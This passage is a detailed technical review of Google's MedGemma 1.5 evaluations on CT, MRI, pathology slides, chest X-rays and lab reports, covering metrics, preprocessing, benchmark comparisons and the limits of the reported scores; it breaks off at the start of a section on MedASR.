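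Gemini 3 Flash scored only 8.5%, although it had beaten MedGemma 1.5 on the internal test. Google thinks MedGemma did better here because its medical training helps it with unfamiliar scans. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why Flash was ahead on the internal test. Flash may have made good use of the patient histories there, which the CT-RATE prompt leaves out. It may also have rarely answered "yes" without a history, which would give it a very low F1 even if it ranked the scans sensibly. Google doesn't report Flash's precision or recall, so there is no way to tell whether this happened.

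Google tested only three models on CT-RATE because the test is slow. The model answers 18 questions per scan, each with up to 21,760 image tokens, so it can process about 392,000 image tokens for a single scan. A dedicated classifier scores all 18 conditions in one pass.

### How dedicated classifiers do

The best comparison comes from *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents NVIDIA's language model for CT and collects CT-RATE scores for more than a dozen others. The NVIDIA team also ran MedGemma 1.5 with Google's prompt and the same three windows, and got a macro F1 of 30.3%. That is a little higher than Google's figure, perhaps partly because NVIDIA tested on 3,002 volumes instead of 1,558. CT-RATE often has several volumes computed from the same scan, and NVIDIA counted each as a separate case.

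| Model | How it decides | Trained on CT-RATE? | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | Language model with a 3D encoder | Yes | 61.4 |
| VoxelFM | 3D encoder with a trained classifier | Yes | 58.1 |
| CT-SSG | Slice encoder with a trained classifier | Yes | 57.2 |
| Pillar-0 | 3D encoder with a trained classifier | Classifier only | 54.4 |
| COLIPRI | Compares the scan with two sentences | Yes | 47.2 |
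| CT-CLIP | Compares the scan with two sentences | Yes | 39.8 |
| Merlin | Compares the scan with two sentences | No | 35.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Language model with a 2D encoder | No | 30.3 |

COLIPRI, CT-CLIP and Merlin can check a scan for a condition without a separate classifier. They turn the scan and two sentences, such as "emphysema is present" and "emphysema is not present", each into a list of numbers, then choose the sentence whose list is closer to the scan's.

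VoxelFM, CT-SSG and Pillar-0 scored nearly twice as high as MedGemma 1.5, but they had the advantage of classifiers trained on CT-RATE's own labels. Those classifiers had learned what this collection's scans look like and what its radiologists tend to report. Merlin scored 35.8% without any training on CT-RATE, and 49.6% after VoxelFM's developers added a classifier trained on CT-RATE to its encoder. If such training helped MedGemma 1.5 as much, it would close about half the gap to VoxelFM.

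Merlin is also the fairest direct comparison in the table, because neither it nor MedGemma 1.5 had trained on CT-RATE. Merlin did better, even though its developers had trained it on about 15,000 abdominal scans, not chest scans. But with a different pair of sentences, its score fell to 30.8%, practically the same as MedGemma's.

The slices that Google's software discards are probably not the main cause of the gap. COLIPRI and NV-Reason-CT both use coarser scans, with points 2 mm apart in every direction, whereas the slices in NVIDIA's run of MedGemma had points 0.75 mm apart. NV-Reason-CT also uses fewer image tokens than MedGemma, at most 13,824 compared with 21,760. But COLIPRI and NV-Reason-CT have 3D encoders trained on tens of thousands of CT volumes, while MedGemma's frozen encoder learned from single slices. NVIDIA didn't test these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which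 matters most.

### Where MedGemma fails on chest scans

Google's CT-RATE results are averages, but Myronenko and colleagues publish a score for each of the 18 conditions.

| Condition | MedGemma 1.5, F1 (%) | VoxelFM, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (hazy or dense areas) | 60.4 | 71.9 |
| Calcium in artery walls | 53.9 | 78.5 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 48.8 | 84.0 |
| Enlarged heart | 44.2 | 54.1 |
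| Hiatal hernia | 24.4 | 41.3 |
| Lung nodule | 16.6 | 66.6 |
| Scarring in the lungs | 11.0 | 54.1 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.9 | 49.2 |

Lung nodules show one of the largest gaps, which is expected because they are small and the model skips slices and compresses 2 cm of tissue into a token. But resolution can't be the whole problem, because MedGemma 1.5 almost never correctly identified fluid around the heart, which is often spread over many slices.

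The hiatal hernia score is odd in a different way. MedGemma 1.5 got exactly 24.39%, and so did ClinFusion-8B, an unrelated language model. The likeliest explanation is that both answered "yes" for every scan. Always saying "yes" gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to $p$, the share of scans with the condition, so the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

whichever model does it. A score of 24.39% would mean that about 14% of the scans show a hiatal hernia. By the same formula, always saying "yes" scores 33% on a condition present in a fifth of the scans. This takes some of the shine off MedGemma 1.5's average of 27% or 30%, because a program that never looked at the scans might get a similar result.

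### Why published F1 scores differ so much

Some published CT-RATE results are far higher than those in NVIDIA's comparison, sometimes for the same model. CT-CLIP's developers reported an F1 of 70.7%, while NVIDIA measured 39.8%. The developers also counted correct identification of scans without a condition, which is easy when most scans don't have it. NVIDIA counted only the F1 for detecting the condition.

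Scores also depend on the choice of threshold. A classifier produces a probability for each condition, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as "yes". AnyMC3D, a group of ten classifiers that work together, reached a macro F1 of 64.6% with a separate threshold for each condition, set using scans held back from training. Without these adjustments, the same ten classifiers scored 42.6%. The adjustment was legitimate because it didn't use the test scans, but it raised the score by 22 points without changing the classifiers themselves.

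*EXACT* (2026), which describes another model for chest CT, chose its thresholds on the same validation scans it used for the final scores. This makes its F1 scores somewhat too high, because the thresholds suit those scans. NVIDIA used a fixed threshold of 0.5 wherever it ran a classifier itself, which is stricter and can make a good classifier look worse than it is.

In Google's test, MedGemma 1.5 answers with a word, so it has no threshold to adjust. A hospital that wants to catch nearly every brain haemorrhage, even at the risk of more false alarms, can't make that trade with a plain "yes" or "no". Since the weights are open, a developer could read the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer and set a threshold on those. NVIDIA read the probabilities from NV-Reason-CT in this way to measure how well it ranks scans. Setting a threshold for each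 condition on a few hundred labelled scans would be much less work than retraining the model.

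## MRI: what the rise from 51% to 65% measures

MedGemma 1.5's biggest gain on 3D scans was on MRI. On Google's balanced internal test, MedGemma 1 scored 51% and MedGemma 1.5 scored 65%. The old model did little better than random guessing. The new one has some ability but still gets more than a third of the answers wrong.

### How Google prepares an MRI study

MRI slices go through most of the same steps as CT slices. Google's software picks out the axial volumes, keeps at most 85 slices and enlarges each one for the encoder. The main difference is that Google rescales the brightness of each volume between its own darkest and brightest points, because MRI has no fixed units.

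If a point has the signal $s$, and the lowest and highest signals in the volume are $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, the point gets the brightness level

$$v = 255 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

With this method, one very bright point can spoil the contrast everywhere else. Suppose two kinds of brain tissue have signals of 400 and 480 in a volume that runs from 0 to 1,000. They get levels of 102 and 122, which are easy to tell apart. If an artefact raises the maximum to 4,000, the levels drop to about 26 and 31. Many MRI programs avoid this by cutting off the most extreme 1% or so of the signals before rescaling, but *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* doesn't mention this step.

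The software then copies the result into the red, green and blue channels, so the encoder receives a grey picture. Two of the channels are therefore redundant, whereas with CT each channel holds a different window. Google could have used the two spare channels for other kinds of MRI image of the same slice, but the volumes would have had to line up exactly, and a frozen encoder might have handled such unfamiliar pictures badly.

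An MRI study usually contains several sequences, which are separate sets of images made with different pulse timings. Google names four that its data includes:

- T1-weighted images, in which fat is bright and water is dark. They show anatomy well.
- T2-weighted images, in which fluid is bright. Swelling and many kinds of damage stand out.
- GRE (gradient echo) and SWI (susceptibility-weighted imaging), two sequences in which traces of blood show up as dark spots.

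Google's list doesn't include diffusion-weighted imaging, the sequence doctors rely on most to find a fresh stroke. The list isn't exhaustive, so the studies may contain it. If they don't, the test's questions about fresh strokes are much harder than they would be for a radiologist.

All the sequences share the limit of 85 slices. For example, a brain study might have T1, T2 and GRE volumes of 30 slices each and an SWI volume of 80. That makes 170 slices, so the software keeps every second one. The model then receives 40 SWI images but only 15 from each of the other sequences, just because the SWI slices are thinner. If the T2 slices are 5 mm thick, a small patch of damage that lies within a single slice has an even chance of being missing from the T2 images.

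The prompt numbers the slices but doesn't name the sequences, so the model has to infer from the image whether a bright area is likely to be fat or fluid. Radiologists often settle this by checking the same spot on two sequences. If MedGemma receives the volumes one after another, the T1 and T2 images of one spot are 15 images, or 3,840 tokens, apart in this example. The model's local layers span only 1,024 tokens, so only its global layers can compare the two images directly.

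### Only axial slices, even for the knee

Axial slices suit the brain, liver and pancreas, which radiologists routinely read in that plane. They suit the knee less well, because radiologists look for tears of the meniscus mainly on sagittal slices, which separate left from right, and coronal slices, which separate front from back.

The shape of the meniscus makes tears harder to see on axial slices than on sagittal or coronal ones. Each knee has two menisci, C-shaped pads of cartilage that lie almost flat between the thighbone and the shinbone. A sagittal or coronal slice cuts through the pad, which appears as a small dark triangle, and a tear appears as a bright line reaching the triangle's edge. An axial slice runs parallel to the pad, which is only a few millimetres thick, so the whole meniscus may fall within one or two slices. Some tears are still visible there, but a horizontal tear,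 which splits the pad into upper and lower layers, runs in the same direction as the slice and can be nearly impossible to see.

Google marks the model's answers against reports by radiologists who could normally look at all three planes, so the model may lose points for tears that nobody could find in the images it received. This makes the knee questions a harder test than ordinary radiology, and a perfect score may be impossible. A developer can send sagittal slices to the model, but the 65% may not apply to them because the MRI studies that Google added to its training were axial, like the test images.

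### The test and the scores

Google's report names seven conditions in the MRI test:

- in the brain, acute infarct (tissue that has recently died from lack of blood, as in a stroke), haemorrhage and multiple sclerosis;
- in the knee, meniscal tears and fractures;
- in the abdomen, liver disease and pancreatic lesions.

Google took the labels from radiologists' reports and asked one yes-or-no question per condition, as in the CT test.

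The right-hand column of the table rescales each score so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100. For example, a model that knew the answer to 29% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 64.7% on average.

| Model | Average accuracy on MRI (%) | Equivalent share of answers known (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.7 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3 | 21 |
| MedGemma 1 27B | 57.4 | 15 |
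| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.5 | 11 |
| MedGemma 1 4B | 51.3 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.1 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | 49.6 | 0 |

Medical training, which included about 48,000 single MRI slices, raised MedGemma 1 4B's score on this test only 0.2 points above that of Gemma 3 4B, the general model it came from. A score of 51.3% would be clearly better than guessing only on a test with more than 5,000 questions.

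This low starting point accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the MRI and CT gains. On CT, MedGemma 1 already scored 58% and the new version reached 61%, a gain of 3 points compared with 14 on MRI. The two final scores are less than 4 points apart.

The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma 1 scored 57.4% without any training on 3D volumes. It uses the same image encoder as the 4-billion-parameter version, so the image tokens may have contained useful information that the smaller language model failed to use. Or the larger model may have made better use of the patient histories, since Google had trained it on health records but not the smaller one. The larger model had no such advantage on CT.

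MedGemma 1.5 also beat both of Google's large closed models, Gemini 3 Flash by 4 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 9. But Google had trained it on scans from the same source as the test, and had used training and validation data to adjust the prompts by hand to suit it. Better prompts for Gemini might have narrowed the gap.

### Is the gain 11, 13 or 14 points?

Google has published different figures for the same improvement. The table in its technical report gives scores of 51.3% and 64.7%, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. In the January announcement, Golden and Mahvar rounded the scores to 51% and 65% before subtracting, which gives 14.

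The best-supported figure for the gain is 13.4 points, but the technical report's abstract gives 11%, a difference too large to be rounding. No model in the table scored 11 points below MedGemma 1.5, and the CT gain in the same sentence of the abstract matches the table. The Hugging Face copy of the model card also gives 51.3% and 64.7%, and its text must date from April 2026 or later because it cites the technical report. The 11% figure most likely comes from an earlier draft or an earlier version of the test.

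The number of conditions also differs. The technical report lists seven and the model card gives a total of ten, but the scores are identical. Either Google left three conditions out of the report's list or one of the counts is wrong. The count affects how to interpret the average, because each condition makes up a seventh of it in one case and a tenth in the other.

The card also warns that Google has not evaluated MedGemma on tasks that involve understanding several images. This can't be right for version 1.5, because the same card lists that version's scores on CT and MRI volumes. The warning is probably left over from MedGemma 1, so other parts of the card may also be out of date.

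MedGemma 1 was wrong on 48.7% of the questions and MedGemma 1.5 on 35.3%, so the new model makes about 28% fewer errors. This figure can be compared with MedASR's "82% fewer errors" because both are relative reductions.

### What 65% would mean for patients

Half the cases in Google's test have the condition, but in a clinic the share is usually much lower. To work out what a "yes" is worth there, you need three numbers: the sensitivity (another name for recall), the specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition). The chance that a "yes" is correct is then

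$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

where PPV stands for positive predictive value. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 65% and that 5% of patients have the condition:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.65 \times 0.05}{0.65 \times 0.05 + 0.35 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0325}{0.365} \approx 0.09$$

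So about 91% of the positive answers would be false alarms. That share depends heavily on how common the condition is.

| Patients with the condition (%) | Chance of the condition after a "yes" (%) | Chance of the condition after a "no" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 65.0 | 35.0 |

A "yes" nearly doubles the odds that the patient has the condition, and a "no" nearly halves them. But neither answer would let a doctor rule the condition in or out in any row of the table. If 20% of patients have the condition, which might be realistic for some knee problems in a specialist clinic, about one in eight patients who get a "no" would still have it.

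The equal split between sensitivity and specificity is an assumption, since Google doesn't publish the two figures for MRI. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the two, so very different models could score 65%. A model with 35% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find about a third of the sick patients, and 27% of its positive results would be right at 5% prevalence. A model with 95% sensitivity and 35% specificity would find nearly all the sick patients but flag about two-thirds of everyone scanned. The first might be useful for moving urgent scans up the queue, but the second would be close to useless for that.

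### How certain is the gain?

Google doesn't give the size of the MRI test either. The technical report lists its new evaluation sets with the number of examples in each, including 1,229 for CT, but the list doesn't include MRI.

The gain is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. If the two models' errors are treated as independent, a test with $n$ questions gives the difference between their scores a standard error of roughly

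$$\sqrt{\frac{0.513 \times 0.487 + 0.647 \times 0.353}{n}} \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,229 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would run from about 9 to 17 points. With only 200, it would run from about 4 to 23, which still excludes zero. So MedGemma 1.5 almost certainly does better on this kind of question than its predecessor, a firmer conclusion than the CT test supports. Its 4-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash is less certain, since by the same method the test would need about 930 questions for that lead to be statistically significant.

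Google doesn't publish separate scores for each condition, for either MRI or CT, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The MRI scores may differ a lot between conditions, because axial slices are poorly suited to showing the meniscus.

### The patient history in the prompt

As in the CT test, the prompt includes the patient's history, which can hint at the answer. For example, "known multiple sclerosis, check for new lesions" largely answers the question about multiple sclerosis, and "twisting injury, knee locks" makes a torn meniscus more likely.

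The right-hand column of the score table shows what share of questions answerable from the histories alone would be enough to explain the score. If the model could answer 29% of the questions that way and guessed the rest, it would score about 65% without any images.

As on CT, the general models' low scores suggest that obvious giveaways aren't very common. Even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 55.5%, although it answers 95% of MedQA questions correctly and should easily recognize a disease that the history names.

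But this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that answers "no" every time scores exactly 50% on a balanced test, so a score near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the text was unhelpful. Also, only MedGemma 1.5 had trained on histories from this network. From its 167,674 MRI training studies, it could have learned which of the referring doctors' phrases tend to precede which findings. A general model could not have learned these local habits, however well it scores on medical exams.

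The CT result is some evidence that the MRI gain came mainly from the images rather than the histories. Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on CT histories and findings in the same way, with more studies, but the CT score rose by only 3 points. If the histories had produced most of the MRI gain, the CT score would probably have risen more. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a history probably helps more with multiple sclerosis or a knee injury than with a lung nodule found by accident.

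The share of the 65% that comes from the images is unknown, because Google doesn't report how much the score would drop if the test were run without images or if each history were paired with another patient's scan.

### Training and test scans from one network

As with CT, the training and test scans come from the same US network of outpatient centres. Google also tested CT performance on volumes from another source, CT-RATE, but reports no such test for MRI.

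An outside test would be even more useful for MRI than for CT, because an MRI scan's appearance depends on the magnet's strength, the manufacturer and the settings each centre uses. Rescaling every volume to the same brightness range removes only part of this variation.

The choice of sequences could also reveal the answer. Centres often use one fixed set of sequences for patients with suspected or known multiple sclerosis and another for patients with headaches. If this network does too, the model could learn which set usually goes with a "yes" and score well without detecting any brain damage. This shortcut would work on new patients from the same network but fail in a hospital that scans everybody the same way. There is no direct evidence that MedGemma 1.5 does this, but a test from a single network can't rule it out.

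The outpatient setting also matters for the acute infarct questions, because people with an obvious stroke usually go to an emergency department. The strokes in this collection may therefore be milder than those in a hospital. The score could understate or overstate how well the model would do in emergencies, depending on whether small strokes are harder to detect and how much the histories help.

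### Google's reply: the scores are a baseline

Google presents 65% as a starting point, not as good enough for patients. Golden and Mahvar call the published results baseline capabilities, and on its developer page for MedGemma, Google says the model's image reading is not "yet clinical-grade". According to the model card, developers should expect to fine-tune the model. On this view, the important measure is how far the score rises once a developer has trained the model on their own scans.

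Golden and Mahvar write that developers "will achieve improved results" by fine-tuning, while the technical report says only that fine-tuning "may improve results". Neither source gives an MRI score for a fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning might raise the score.

In one sense, the 13-point gain is already a fine-tuning result, because it came from further training on scans from the same network as the test scans. Few developers will have 167,674 studies to train on, and a hospital that trains the model further on a few thousand of its own scans won't necessarily gain another 13 points.

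Fine-tuning could still help because a developer can focus on one condition, use labels that a specialist has checked, and choose the right plane and sequences for the task. According to the developer page, users can also fine-tune the image encoder together with the language model. Google kept the encoder frozen for version 1.5, so its results don't show how much MRI performance would improve if the encoder were trained on more MRI scans.

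*Beyond Fluency* (2026) describes one such project, which fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma to write reports on sagittal MRI images of the lower spine. Google's MRI test includes neither sagittal images nor the lower spine. Unlike Google's prompts, the project's prompts named the MRI sequence, and its experiments compared T1-weighted images, T2-weighted images and the two together.

The project used QLoRA, a method that keeps the cost down by leaving the original parameters alone. For a large grid of parameters $W$ inside the model, the method trains two much smaller grids, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product:

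$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has a million parameters. If $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, training adjusts only 16,000. QLoRA also stores the original parameters in 4 bits each to save memory. In *Beyond Fluency*, QLoRA training adjusted 20.4 million of 4.32 billion parameters, or 0.47%. Because there is so little to train and store, a hospital research group could run such a project.

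Writing spine reports is a different task from answering yes-or-no questions about brains, knees and abdomens, so results on one can't be used to estimate scores on the other. To measure how fine-tuning affects accuracy on questions like Google's, a developer would have to run the same balanced test before and after training, preferably with scans from a second hospital and with the histories removed in one run.

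Developers get less help preparing MRI scans than CT scans. Golden and Mahvar link to tutorial notebooks for CT volumes and pathology slides, but not for MRI. Google Cloud offers software that prepares MRI volumes on its servers, but a hospital that wants to keep its scans on site has to write its own code to select the volumes, rescale the brightness and divide the 85 slices among the sequences. Small differences between that code and Google's could change the scores.

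## Pathology slides, chest X-rays and lab reports

MedGemma 1.5 can now also write a short diagnosis from a whole pathology slide, mark where an organ lies on a chest X-ray, judge whether a condition has changed between two X-rays, and copy the values in a lab report into structured data. The table gives the scores from *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* as percentages. Each row uses a different measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

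| Task | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a slide | 2.3 | 2.2 | 49.4 | 12.2 |
| Locating anatomy on an X-ray | 5.7 | 3.1 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| Comparing two X-rays | 59.0 | 61.1 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| Lab reports (average of four sets) | 67 | 60 | 78 | 89 |

Two of these gains are far larger than the ones on CT and MRI. But in its list of test sets, Google labels none of these tests "out of distribution", the term for data from a source that played no part in developing the model. In most cases, Google had trained the model on examples from the same collection as the test.

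### How a slide becomes 126 patches

A pathology slide holds a thin slice of tissue, which a scanner photographs through a microscope. At 10x magnification, each pixel is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, so 2 square centimetres of tissue make an image of about 200 million pixels. MedGemma's encoder accepts 0.8 million pixels at a time.

Google's software first uses colour to separate the tissue from the empty glass. It then picks a magnification of 5x, 10x or 20x at random and cuts the tissue into squares of 896 by 896 pixels that don't overlap. If there are more than 126 squares, it keeps 126 of them, chosen at random, in their original order. The 126 squares take up 32,256 tokens, about 50% more than a CT scan. Google could include the extra images because a pathologist's diagnosis is much shorter than the text that goes with a CT scan.

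The random choice of magnification greatly affects what the model receives. In the example, all the tissue fits at 5x, but with much less detail. At 10x it fills about 250 squares, and the software discards half of them. At 20x it fills about 1,000 and the software discards seven in eight, so a tiny cluster of cancer cells within a single square would probably be missing from the input.

The prompt names the specimen, for example "colon biopsy", and asks for a brief diagnostic text.

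### High overlap with the wrong diagnosis

Google scores the text with ROUGE-L, the same measure of word overlap that it used as a reward in training. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. If that series has $\ell$ words, the model's text $m$ words and the pathologist's text $n$ words, the usual form of the score is

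$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m + n}$$

Here is an invented example:

- Pathologist: "prostate tissue with chronic inflammation, no carcinoma identified"
- Model: "prostate tissue with chronic inflammation, carcinoma identified"

All seven of the model's words appear in the pathologist's eight, so the score is 14/15, or 93%. But the model has diagnosed cancer in a patient who doesn't have it. A correct answer such as "benign prostate with longstanding inflammation" would match only three words and score 46%.

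Google defends its use of ROUGE-L by citing *PolyPath* (Ahmed, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a specialised pathology model that Google built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Pathologists rated some of PolyPath's diagnoses, and the average ROUGE-L score rose with the rating. But the scores varied widely at any given rating, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that such measures can't replace expert review. In one of their published examples, the pathologist reported acute inflammation and no sign of fungus in an oesophagus biopsy. PolyPath correctly identified the inflammation but added a herpesvirus and a fungus, and both reviewers objected that neither was there.

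### Does MedGemma match PolyPath?

The rise from 2.2 to 49.4 probably exaggerates how much more the new model can recognise. On multiple-choice questions about single patches, MedGemma 1 scored 69.8% and MedGemma 1.5 scored 70.0%, so the old model could already recognise a fair amount of pathology. Its low score may have come from writing long answers. If a pathologist's diagnosis has 5 words and a model includes all of them in a 200-word answer, the score is only 5%. Google doesn't publish the old model's answers, but long answers would also help explain Gemini 3 Pro's score of 12.2. MedGemma 1.5 had learned the pathologists' brief wording in training.

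PolyPath is a better comparison because it was also trained on pathologists' reports. It scored 49.8, and Golden and Mahvar say MedGemma 1.5 matches it. The scores are close, which is impressive for a 4-billion-parameter model that also handles many other tasks, but they come from different test sets: 4,763 specimens for PolyPath and 9,614 pairs of slides and diagnoses for MedGemma.

MedGemma keeps all 256 tokens for each slide patch but accepts only 126 patches, whereas PolyPath can take in about 40,000 patches but averages each one's tokens into a single token.

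Both scores are for single-slide specimens, which are easier. At least 63% of the specimens in PolyPath's data had more than one slide, and PolyPath's score fell to 36.4 on those with ten or more. Google doesn't report how MedGemma 1.5 does on such specimens.

There is also no published review by pathologists of MedGemma 1.5's diagnoses. Two pathologists compared PolyPath's text with the original reports for 104 specimens, each with two to five slides, and judged it at least as good 68% of the time. The ROUGE-L score doesn't show whether MedGemma would do better or worse than that. There is no published test of either model on slides from another hospital.

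### Drawing a box around an organ

For the second task, the model receives a frontal chest X-ray and a question such as "Where is the right lung?" It returns the coordinates of a rectangle, as fractions of the image's height and width. The task covers normal anatomy, so a good score doesn't show that the model can locate a tumour.

The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover:

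$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of box 1} + \text{area of box 2} - \text{area of overlap}}$$

Suppose the correct box is 0.40 wide and 0.50 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 0.10 too far to the right. Each box has an area of 0.20. They overlap in a strip 0.30 wide with an area of 0.15, so the IoU is

$$\frac{0.15}{0.20 + 0.20 - 0.15} = 0.60$$

MedGemma 1.5's average of 38% is the score a box of the right size would get if it were shifted sideways by 45% of its width. That is accurate enough to show roughly which part of the chest a sentence refers to, but not to measure a heart.

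The same error lowers the score more on a small structure. A box that is 0.05 too far to the right scores 78% on a lung 0.40 wide, but only 23% on a structure 0.08 wide. Google doesn't publish separate scores for each structure, so the average may combine good results on lungs with poor ones on small structures.

The test images come from Chest ImaGenome, a public dataset of 242,072 X-rays from one US hospital. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021), in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, describe how software drew boxes around up to 29 parts of the chest. Doctors then checked 1,000 images, and the software's boxes had an average IoU of at least 93% with the corrected ones for every part checked. The doctors started from the software's boxes, which probably raised the agreement, but label errors still can't explain a score of 38%.

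Google compares MedGemma with CoCa-CXR, a model for pairs of chest X-rays, and gives CoCa-CXR a score of 30.7% to 34.4%. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *CoCa-CXR* as the averages for the earlier and the later image. But their table also gives later-image scores for ten structures, from 18% for the lower corner of the left lung to 81% for the whole right lung, and those ten scores average 53%. The paper doesn't explain why the reported average is lower. Perhaps the small structures came up more often in the test. Until someone runs both models on the same boxes, it isn't clear that MedGemma 1.5 is better.

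A purpose-built detector probably does better than either. *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes one trained on 166,512 Chest ImaGenome X-rays. Its boxes closely matched the correct ones in most cases. A detector like this is a good first choice for a developer who only needs boxes.

Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on the task using reinforcement learning with 39,968 Chest ImaGenome examples. The test images were not among them, but they come from the same hospital, and the same software drew their boxes. The gain shows that a small model can learn to draw boxes from a moderate number of examples, but the model has not been tested on this task with another hospital's X-rays.

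### Better, worse or the same?

Doctors often repeat a chest X-ray to check whether a treatment is working. For this task, the model receives an earlier and a later X-ray and must classify a condition as improved, stable or worsened. The two images take up only 512 tokens, so even the language model's local layers, which span 1,024 tokens, can compare them directly.

The test, MS-CXR-T, comes from Microsoft. Bannur, Hyland and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, describe it as 1,326 labelled pairs covering five conditions and reviewed by a radiologist. The measure is macro accuracy, which here means the equally weighted average of the accuracy on each of the three answers, so a model that always answers "stable" scores 33%.

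MedGemma 1.5 scored 65.7% on macro accuracy, up from 61.1%. If the measure were plain accuracy and the two models' errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about 1 to 8 points. The gain in macro accuracy is less certain because that measure gives rarer answers as much weight as common ones. The gain is probably real but could be small.

Google's table wrongly compares MedGemma 1.5 with Microsoft's specialised model BioViL-T. It lists BioViL-T's score as 68.5%, the best outside result and almost 3 points above MedGemma 1.5, but Bannur and colleagues report that figure for only one condition, oedema. Chen and colleagues give BioViL-T's average over all five conditions, along with their own model's scores.

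| Condition | BioViL-T (%) | CoCa-CXR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 68.5 | 71.8 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 67.0 | 68.1 |
| Pneumonia | 61.9 | 56.4 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | 61.1 | 69.6 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lungs) | 42.6 | 59.3 |
| Average | 60.2 | 65.0 |

If Google's 65.7% is also an average over the five conditions, MedGemma 1.5 is more than 5 points ahead of BioViL-T and about level with CoCa-CXR, which means Google's report understates the model's performance here.

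It's less clear where the ability comes from. Google removed mentions of change over time from the X-ray reports before the first stage of training. Developers often do this because a phrase like "improved since yesterday" makes no sense next to a single image, and a model that learns such phrases may refer to earlier scans that don't exist. But Chest ImaGenome, which Google used later, contains labels for whether a finding has improved, worsened or stayed the same. Google describes the data as including sequential images but doesn't say whether it trained on those labels. If it did, MedGemma had no unfair advantage over BioViL-T and CoCa-CXR, which both used labels from the dataset.

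Chest ImaGenome and MS-CXR-T draw on the same hospital's X-rays, so this gain, too, is weak evidence of how the model would perform at other hospitals. The extra X-ray training barely improved disease recognition in single images. On CheXpert, the chest X-ray set from a different source, the F1 score went from 48.1% to 48.2%.

A developer can check a model by swapping the two X-rays, which should change "improved" to "worsened". Chen and colleagues show one case in which CoCa-CXR's description reversed this way. Google has not published such a check for MedGemma 1.5.

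### From a lab report to structured data

Many lab results reach a doctor as a PDF or a scan, which other software can't easily search or plot. For this task, Google turns each page into an image and asks the model to list every test in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The line "Haemoglobin 13.2 g/dL" should become an entry with the name "Haemoglobin", the result "13.2" and the unit "g/dL". The prompt also asks for details such as the specimen and the time of collection. A program then pairs the model's entries with the correct ones and calculates an F1 score.

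Google used four test sets, three of its own and one public.

| Test set | Reports in the test | Reports in training | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR Dataset 2 | 170 | 1,539 | 84 | 78 | 91 |
| EHR Dataset 3 | 702 | 6,214 | 61 | 50 | 71 |
| EHR Dataset 4 (synthetic) | 56 | 497 | 41 | 25 | 64 |
| Mendeley (public) | 14 | None listed | 83 | 85 | 85 |

The average rose from 60% to 78%, the 18-point gain that Golden and Mahvar announced. More than half of the gain comes from the 56 synthetic reports, which a program generated from templates for US lab reports. Counting every report equally would raise the gain to about 20 points, because Dataset 3, by far the largest set, improved by 21.

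MedGemma 1 scored lower than its base model, Gemma 3 4B, on all three of Google's own test sets, so part of MedGemma 1.5's 18-point average gain over MedGemma 1 only recovers that loss. MedGemma 1.5's average is about 10 points higher than Gemma 3 4B's.

The score rose on all three sets that Google had used for training and stayed at 85% on the Mendeley set, the only one with no listed training examples. You'd expect this if the model had mainly learned the layouts of particular labs' reports. But the Mendeley set has only 14 images, and Gemini 3 Pro reached only 90% on it, so any improvement would probably have been small and hard to detect. A hospital would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred of its own reports, with separate error counts for results and units, since a missing collection time matters much less than a potassium level of 5.1 copied as 51.

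## MedASR: how it turns dictation into text

MedASR has about a fourteenth as many parameters as Whisper large-v3. Google kept it small partly by leaving out the decoder, the part of Whisper that writes text one token at a time. Without a decoder, MedASR is less likely to get stuck repeating a phrase but more likely to misspell a word.

### Why dictation is hard

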